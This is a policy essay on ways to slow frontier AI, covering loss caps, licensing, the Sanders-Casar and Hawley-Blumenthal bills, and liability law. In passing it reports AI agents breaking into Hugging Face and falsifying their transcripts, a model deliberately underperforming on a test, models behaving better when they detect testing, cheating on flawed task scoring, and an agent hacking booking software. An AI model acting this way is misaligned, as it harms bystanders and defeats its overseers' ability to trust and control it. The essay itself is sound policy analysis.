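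The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki argues that log-perplexity reflects many abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, during which some dangerous behaviour may appear.

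Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit, a body to check compliance, or a penalty. Choosing the figure would be difficult because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

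Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but argued that a limit on loss alone would fail. These are some of Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
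| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so although a low loss shows that a model is strong, a model with a high loss may be strong too.

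Kaplan also thinks that companies could evade a loss limit with almost no sacrifice. Small changes late in pretraining can worsen the loss without weakening the finished model, and customers don't choose a model for its loss figure. A company could lower its score on the capability index only by selling a worse product or lying. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results because, as Mowshowitz notes, loss varies with the training data and with how a company splits text into tokens. An outside evaluator could correct for differences in tokens by measuring loss per character on the same secret text for every model, but this would not correct for deliberate changes to training.

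Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring of one task is flawed. In the company's audit, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained model got stronger. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for the audit. However, models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read.

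Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, the capability index rose about 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did at the frontier of those models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies under a cap would have more reason to improve whatever the cap didn't cover. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a rule meant to slow development, but a halt would need other limits as well.

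Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning. Companies would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside inspectors with employee-like access, called embedded evaluators, would check the figures on unreleased models.

### Can a rule define recursive self-improvement?

Kaplan's underlying aim is to prevent "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but that phrase is too vague for a legal prohibition. A programmer who accepts an AI system's correction to a line of training code is already using AI to build AI, and so, on a much larger scale, is a lab whose model plans, runs and interprets a month of experiments. A prohibition would need a defined threshold between these two cases.

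A pause could limit how much AI speeds up research, but measuring a speed-up requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. If a company's project took six months and experts think that people alone would have needed between nine and eighteen, AI sped up the work by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. Under a legal limit of 2, nobody could say whether the company had broken the law, and a prosecutor would find it hard to prove a case.

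The share of work that AI does is easier to count, but small changes in it can greatly affect how fast a project goes. If AI finishes its part almost instantly and people do the rest one step after another, the project goes ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, twenty times as fast at 95%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A limit of 95% would have to be measured very precisely to mean much, and the company could influence the measurement because it decides how to divide work into tasks.

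Lawmakers could require a person to approve every important change to a model or its training. A court could easily establish whether someone had approved a change, but it would have more trouble deciding whether that person understood it, particularly if AI systems were proposing hundreds of changes a day.

Dario Amodei has suggested that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research, as 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The company could keep using older models for that research in the meantime. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce the next and the delay adds 30, a company gets about three generations a year instead of four. The drafter would still need to define AI research and say when training ends, since companies can keep training a model after they start using it.

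A rule like this is at least specific enough to enforce, because it concerns what one model did between two dates. Inspectors could check the company's access logs, provided the model could not falsify them. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

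## Who would get a licence, and who would decide?

A conditional pause ends when somebody decides that a developer may go ahead. That decision is a licence, whatever the statute calls it. Most proposals since 2023 set conditions, but these have little effect until the law names who judges whether a company has met them.

### From application to revocation

Suppose Aldmoor, the invented company that trained its model in secret, had applied for a licence instead. It would have to apply before training, because a licence required only for release would not cover models used only inside the company. In its application, Aldmoor would describe the planned compute, the data centres, the security around the weights, the abilities it expected, and the test results that would make it stop training. Developers often cannot predict which abilities will appear, so a sensible agency would give permission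 in stages and require new tests during training, perhaps each time the compute used had doubled.

Aldmoor could test the model itself, hire an auditor or hand the model to government testers. Its own staff know the model best but want it to pass, and an auditor that Aldmoor picks and pays will want to be hired again. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency can reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a fund that all applicants pay into. It may still need government staff for weapons-related tests, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

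The evidence will rarely be clear. Suppose the testers find that the model gives novices some help with dangerous pathogens, and that Aldmoor's safeguards block 99% of such requests. The agency should probably refuse a licence if Aldmoor has to prove that the model is safe, but Aldmoor may well get one on the same evidence if the agency has to prove that the model is dangerous. The statute also needs a deadline for the agency's decision and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. When the agency is short-staffed, automatic approval would let models through unexamined, while automatic refusal would prolong the pause.

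A licence would probably carry conditions, such as monitoring, incident reports and a ban on publishing the weights. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a US agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action. An AI agency would need to act under the safety exception within hours, given how quickly OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

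If the agency refuses, Aldmoor can appeal to a federal court. The judges would normally decide whether the agency had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, without rerunning the tests. If the court suspended the refusal during the appeal, Aldmoor could publish the weights before the court ruled against it, so the statute should keep refusals in force until the appeal ends. People who think a licence is too lenient would find it harder to sue, because they must show that the licence harms them in particular. Most legal challenges would therefore come from applicants.

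### How licensing entered the debate

In May 2023, two months after the open letter, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea in more detail. Korinek had written the agency blueprint that the Future of Life Institute adopted, and some of his co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

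"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a 2023 paper, argues that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that abilities spread quickly once somebody steals or publishes a model. It proposes registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, a process for writing safety standards, and ways to make companies comply, including licensing. It discusses licences for training as well as for release, because a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals it before release. It also warns that such measures could be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023.

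Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Dario Amodei moved toward stricter regulation, asking in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block a release. If the government does nothing, this power is weaker than a licensing rule, because the model goes on sale instead of staying off the market.

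Amodei's essay competed with other proposals, including a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published on June 2 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

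Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban some systems and temporarily pause others, then set up a licensing scheme.

The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it outperforms human cognition across most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary from three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader first definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily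 modify to do so.

The ban also covers weaker systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment includes internal use.

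The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, companies would need the department's charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A board of experts would advise the department. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

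People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. So an executive who knew of a serious risk that a model had a banned trait, and went ahead anyway, could be guilty without meaning to break the law.

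The weakest part of the design is the condition for ending the pause. Large agencies always have vacancies, so "fully staffed" needs a numerical threshold. The Senate would also have to confirm the president's nominee to head the department, which can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could fill them quickly and issue very lenient rules. A better condition would list the rules the department must issue, require it to show that it can run the tests, and specify what happens if it has done neither after two years.

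### Would the models now on sale be legal?

The compute threshold is the easiest part to apply. The pause would cover further work on a 2023 system like GPT-4, but would not cover any of Anthropic's much stronger 2026 models that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

The main definition of superintelligence depends on which humans the AI is compared with. A current model probably answers questions about contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar better than most people do, but most people are not lawyers, chemists or speakers of Portuguese. The same model would do much worse in a comparison with specialists in each field. "Most domains or tasks" also requires a list of tasks, since a model could pass or fail depending on whether the list gives more weight to exam questions or to running a project for a year. The change from "match or exceed" to exceeding humans makes the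 threshold slightly higher but doesn't specify which humans or tasks to use.

The other definition is even harder to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so a prosecutor would have to argue from related abilities, such as hacking and persuasion.

The precursor traits are the biggest problem because current models already have some of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately made mistakes in the arithmetic test by Meinke and colleagues, which looks a lot like a capacity to deceive humans. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to make biological or similar weapons. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter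 AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies have already built.

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the extra 1. Without that help the rate would be below 1.5, so AI made progress at least a third faster. Lawyers could dispute whether a third counts as "greatly" under the research trait, but the trait also covers a capacity to "automate" research, which, as Reason points out, has no such qualifier.

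If this reading is right, the bill would not only pause development but also force companies to withdraw models that millions of people use. The department could not grant final approval to anything similar, because the ban on precursor traits has no end date. The charter would be useful mainly for systems that took more than 10^25 operations to train yet have none of the six traits. Developers could try to remove a trait under the department's supervision, but that would damage the product, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them to attack, and much of AI research is programming.

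"Automate the process" could be read more narrowly to mean doing all of AI research without people, which would exclude most systems on sale. US courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests that the sponsors don't expect mass withdrawals. But an executive facing 20 years in prison would not want to guess how a court would rule. Congress could fix much of this by setting a measurable threshold for each trait and writing separate rules for models already in use.

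In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how the bill would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

### The case for the bill and the first objections

The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to promises they have already made. The September 3 statement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" in some circumstances and similar commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic. The sponsors argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. That is too strong for OpenAI, which paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI set its own terms for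 resuming, which supports the sponsors' main point. Casar said that leaving companies to set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Some people inside the industry support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026). According to the same report, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

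The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wanted safety work to proceed alongside development and expected China to continue developing AI whatever the United States did. ITIF issued the statement on September 3, when the full text of the ban was not yet available, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so it does not discuss charters or precursor traits.

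Castro's point about benefits is strong if the pause is long or if the ban covers current models. The point about speculation is less persuasive after July, at least for hacking and loss of control, but it is no weaker for human extinction. On China, the sponsors answer that the bill would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence the aim of US diplomacy. But the domestic pause would take effect even without an agreement, and some people in the industry object to that.

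Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that worries about superintelligence, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Testing without a veto

U.S. Congress' *S. 2938* (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had already put one such approach before the Senate. The bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

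The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because it runs the national laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. It already has supercomputers, secure buildings and staff who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. It has less experience with consumer products or overseeing companies. Using an existing department would avoid the wait for a new one. In the Sanders and Casar bill, that wait determines how long the pause lasts.

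S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, does not create a licence. A developer that cooperates with the required evaluations may deploy its model even if the results are alarming. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 plan for access to computing power had the same gap. The bill leaves the decision to Congress, which would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, still praises the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the evaluations would cover loss of control and scheming, and that the options for managing superintelligence include even nationalisation. According to BillTrack50, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

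S. 2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly than S. 5493 does. According to AGORA's online copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a system must have all three of the following traits, or be easy to modify so that it does: long-term autonomy, performance that matches or exceeds that of humans across most domains, and a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. In S. 5493, one precursor is enough. Vagueness is also less of a problem in S. 2938 because the bill uses the term mainly to tell officials what to study, and a researcher can work with a loose definition more easily than a jury can.

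The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold looks like a mistake after Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, since most of the Claude models released that year would be exempt.

### License the model or regulate the company?

Both bills base regulation on the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued that regulators of frontier AI should focus on the company instead. They suggested triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustration. They did not propose a pause or licensing, but their argument is relevant to how a licensing scheme should work.

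Part of the case is that compute thresholds become less useful over time. The rest is that danger also comes from failures of an organisation, such as stolen weights, careless internal use and ignored warnings, which can involve several models at once. The Hugging Face breach, a year later, fits this argument well, since it involved an unreleased model, a shared server with security flaws and a warning sign that leaders did not recognise. An inspector with a right to examine OpenAI's security and incident records might have found these problems, which an inspection of one finished model before release would have missed.

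A spending trigger also exempts most start-ups. California's SB 53 similarly applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A company-level rule can miss a small company with a dangerous model. At the prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so Aldmoor could train such a model every month and spend less than $200 million a year on computing. Officials would also hesitate to use the rule's final sanction, taking away permission to operate, against a large company, because this would cut off hospitals, banks and government offices that use its models. Blocking one new model is a smaller step and therefore a more believable threat.

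S. 5493 charters companies and also requires approval for their systems. Combining the two seems right for a pause. A company's permission could depend on security, monitoring and honest reporting, which change slowly, while approval of each system could depend on test results. A small developer that crossed the compute threshold would need approval for that one system and could skip most of the company-level duties.

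### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Critics of licensing have long suspected that the leading developers want it because it would keep out competitors. If an application cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and security work, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year and 40% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. It would also more than double the cost of a $14 million training run. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, made this objection to a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would direct the Department of Energy to develop certification and licensing requirements. It said that established developers might do fine under that system, while start-ups would do worse.

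A new agency could also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. It would get much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Politicians can capture an agency too. A government could threaten to withhold a company's licence for reasons unrelated to safety, such as how its chatbot answers questions about the president.

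Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly all start-ups, but a threshold of 10^25 operations exempts fewer of them as computing gets cheaper. The agency would protect start-ups better if it scaled fees to a company's size, published the reasons for every decision, and gave free access to government testers so that a small company need not hire its own. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, and a rule allowing refusals only on listed safety grounds, would limit political pressure. The leading companies' conduct is mixed evidence, since Altman asked for licences in 2023 and opposed prior approval two years later. During a pause, incumbents keep their advantage whether or not licences exist, because they already have the best models and nobody else may build one.

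### Queues and staff

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has objected to a "DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office where Americans get driving licences and is notorious for long waits.

A licensing agency can quickly build up a backlog. If it has three teams and each needs eight weeks to examine a model, it can handle about 19 models a year. If developers submit 30, the backlog grows by roughly 11 a year, and after two years a new applicant waits more than a year for a decision. In nuclear licensing, NuScale spent more than $500 million on its application for a small reactor design, filed it at the end of 2016, and got the regulator's approval in 2020. Companies can produce a new generation of AI models in a few months, so they could produce many generations during a review that long.

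A queue for licences would slow whichever company is waiting, including one that wants to replace a risky model with a safer one. Supporters of a pause may not see the queue as a flaw, because it slows development. An agency could shorten the wait by reviewing security fixes first and using short reviews for small changes to approved models. It could also charge fees to pay for more review teams, but it might then depend on the companies for its budget.

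Money alone would not solve the staffing problem, because the standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers many times that. Congress can exempt an agency from the scale, as it has for some financial regulators. Specialists from the companies can also work at the agency for a year or two, which adds expertise but makes regulatory capture more likely. A pause would make recruitment somewhat easier, since researchers barred from training new models would have less to do. S. 5493 depends on a similar effect, because the industry would have to wait while the department hired.

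### Models that anyone can download

Revoking a licence has no practical effect once the weights are public, and users can remove safeguards with a modest amount of further training. Publishing the weights therefore needs a separate, stricter approval, which should assume that somebody will remove every safeguard. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by exempting open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

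Published weights let universities and small companies study and adapt a strong model without asking its developer, and they limit the power of the few companies that sell access. The 2023 critics who wanted power to be less concentrated would have reason to oppose a licence that only closed models could get. An agency could let a developer publish a model's weights once comparable models had been in wide use for, say, a year without serious harm.

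S. 5493 has another problem because it bans possession. A student who had downloaded a model with one of the six traits could be breaking the law, although criminal penalties would apply only if the student had been at least reckless. The strongest published models come from China, where a US agency has no authority to refuse a licence. The agency could stop American companies from hosting such a model, but private copies would be very hard to find.

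### Licensing without proof of safety

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a model is safe enough, and no agreed test exists. Part of the difficulty is that testing cannot easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a model commits a dangerous act with probability *p* on each task. The chance of no dangerous acts in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives roughly 3/*n* as the largest plausible *p* after *n* clean tests. With 10,000 clean tests, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it could commit up to 3,000 dangerous acts a day. Lowering that maximum to one a day would take 30 million clean tests, and even those would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested.

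Matthew Barnett's fear of an indefinite pause comes from the same problem. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would avoid such a pause, but the agency would then rarely be able to refuse a licence.

Regulators of nuclear plants and railways often ask for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot do serious harm. If the model can, the developer would have to show that controls would stop it even if it tried to cause harm. An agency can test the controls by hiring people to attack them, and it can limit the number of copies or the tools they may use until the evidence improves. The case would still depend on judgment, but a company could pass or fail it, which is not true of the 2023 letter's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

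## Who would pay for harm, and could liability slow development?

A licensing agency has to judge a model before it hurts anyone, while liability law applies afterwards, when an injured person sues for compensation. A pause would not end such claims, because companies would keep running the models they had already released. By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

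A model trained in breach of the pause might do more damage, because its developer would be hiding it from outside testers who could have caught its faults. If the weights then leaked, there might be nobody to sue. P.A. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability can work for OpenAI's agents but does not cover agents with no owner.

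The Hugging Face breach is a good case for trying out the legal rules, because the victim had no part in OpenAI's test.

### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, as Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (A tort is a civil wrong other than a broken contract.) To win a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, broke that duty, and thereby caused a loss the law compensates.

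Carelessness looks like the easiest part to prove. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, and staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 another alert showed that someone had gained administrator control of the internal software server. OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the tests on July 7, three days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. A jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have restarted the tests.

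The harm must also have been foreseeable. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI could have predicted harm of that general kind, not an attack on that particular company, and the alerts would help it do so. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face and that they got past existing controls. The lack of instructions is a weak defence, since a company can be careless without intending harm. The point about controls is stronger, because reasonable precautions can still fail.

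OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred that defense for any company that developed, modified or used the AI system. The company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

Causation seems straightforward, since the break-in would probably not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test in June. But somebody had left working credentials online. If Hugging Face was careless with them and a jury assigned it 20% of the blame, the company would recover 80% of its loss in most states.

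The biggest obstacle is duty, because American courts seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly financial. The hospitals in the Aldmoor example, whose payment systems failed, could face the same obstacle. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, so a court would have to extend that duty to internal tests.

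Proving fault is also difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

Negligence law is also limited as a tool for a pause, because courts look at how carefully someone acted and not at whether the activity was worth the risk. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI the same way. A court would ask whether OpenAI isolated its agents properly, but probably not whether it should have been building agents that could exploit hundreds of software flaws.

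### Product liability

In a product liability case, the claimant must show that a product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the injury. Many courts call a design defective only if the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

OpenAI found that the controls in ChatGPT can make its model far less likely to attack infrastructure. If a company sold an agent without comparable controls and the agent broke into somebody's network, the claimant might use this finding as evidence that a safer design was possible.

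Hugging Face could not easily use this argument, because OpenAI was not selling the model. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability also fails to cover stolen weights and many open-source releases. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. During a pause, product liability would therefore matter mainly for commercial models already on the market.

### Strict liability

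Under strict liability, the owner of a tiger must pay if it mauls someone, even if the cage was strong. US courts apply the same rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", such as blasting with dynamite. The claimant must show that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that the harm resulted from the danger that makes it so.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School proposes adding advanced AI to the list, because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions a developer takes. Hugging Face could then win without proving anything about alerts or restarts. Porcaro also suggests making the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable, which would let Aldmoor's victims collect from the three data centres that rented out the chips. Cloud companies would then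 have a financial reason to find out what their customers were training, which would make a pause easier to enforce.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, whereas most hacking causes financial loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A legislature could change both rules. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable only for catastrophic harm (Alex Tsalidis, 2026, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*).

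Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability gained support in October 2026, but warned that it could curtail open-source development. A developer who publishes weights cannot monitor what people do with them, and might have to pay for all the harm that results. Kahn also thought strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the service itself.

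In the first major lawsuit over the breach, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The case does not depend on any of the standards above, but it may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, because the law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

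### Customers, criminals and bystanders

Once a company has released a model, other people's choices usually contribute to any harm it causes. Axios reported that a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and bumped another customer. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the others.

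Courts have often refused to hold a company liable for a third party's deliberate crime unless the company should have foreseen it. AI developers will find it hard to call such crimes unforeseeable, because they test their models before release for usefulness in hacking and weapons work.

Causation is harder to prove in misuse cases. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a certain attack without a model and 20% can with one. Of every 20 successful attacks by novices using the model, 15 would not have happened without it, so there is a 75% chance that the model made the difference in any one attack. Civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not, so a court should find for the victim on this point. If 12% could succeed without the model, the chance would fall to 40%, and every victim would lose even though two in five of the attacks would not have happened without the model.

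An AI system can cause harm without any human being at fault. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would make the developer liable if the conduct would be a tort when done by a human, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on a state of mind, if a jury would infer an intention from a person's conduct, it would presume the same intention in the AI system unless the developer rebutted this.

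Victims of this kind usually have no contract with the developer. They do not need one to sue in tort, and the developer's terms of service do not bind them. But they have no influence over the developer before the harm occurs. The owner of a hacked email account, for example, was never a customer and so cannot switch to a competitor as a dissatisfied customer could. Weil considers this the main reason market pressure alone produces too little safety work.

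### How liability could slow development

Suppose a company has a model ready for release, with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage in its first year. The expected harm is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Six more months of safety work would cut the chance to 0.03% and the expected harm to $300 million, but would cost the company $400 million in lost profit. If the company has to pay for all the harm, waiting reduces its expected liability by $700 million, which is more than the profit it loses, so it waits. If it pays for none, it releases the model at once.

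In this case, liability would have caused a six-month delay without a compute threshold, an agency or a list of forbidden abilities. Under negligence, the company would wait only if it expected a court to treat the extra six months as part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for harm whether or not it had taken reasonable care, so it would consider the whole risk when deciding whether to wait. People who want slower development tend to prefer strict liability for this reason.

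Weil argues that liability works even when experts disagree about the danger, because nobody has to settle the disagreement in advance. This is true of compensation, but deterrence depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is, whereas a pause would bind it regardless. If its managers put the chance of disaster at 0.001%, their expected liability is $10 million, and they see no reason to wait.

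Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard partly because strict liability could slow development too much. Under strict liability, developers pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a model might bring the public $10 billion in benefits, earn its developer $2 billion of that, and cause $3 billion in expected harm. Under full strict liability, the developer would keep it off the market, and the public would lose a net benefit of $7 billion.

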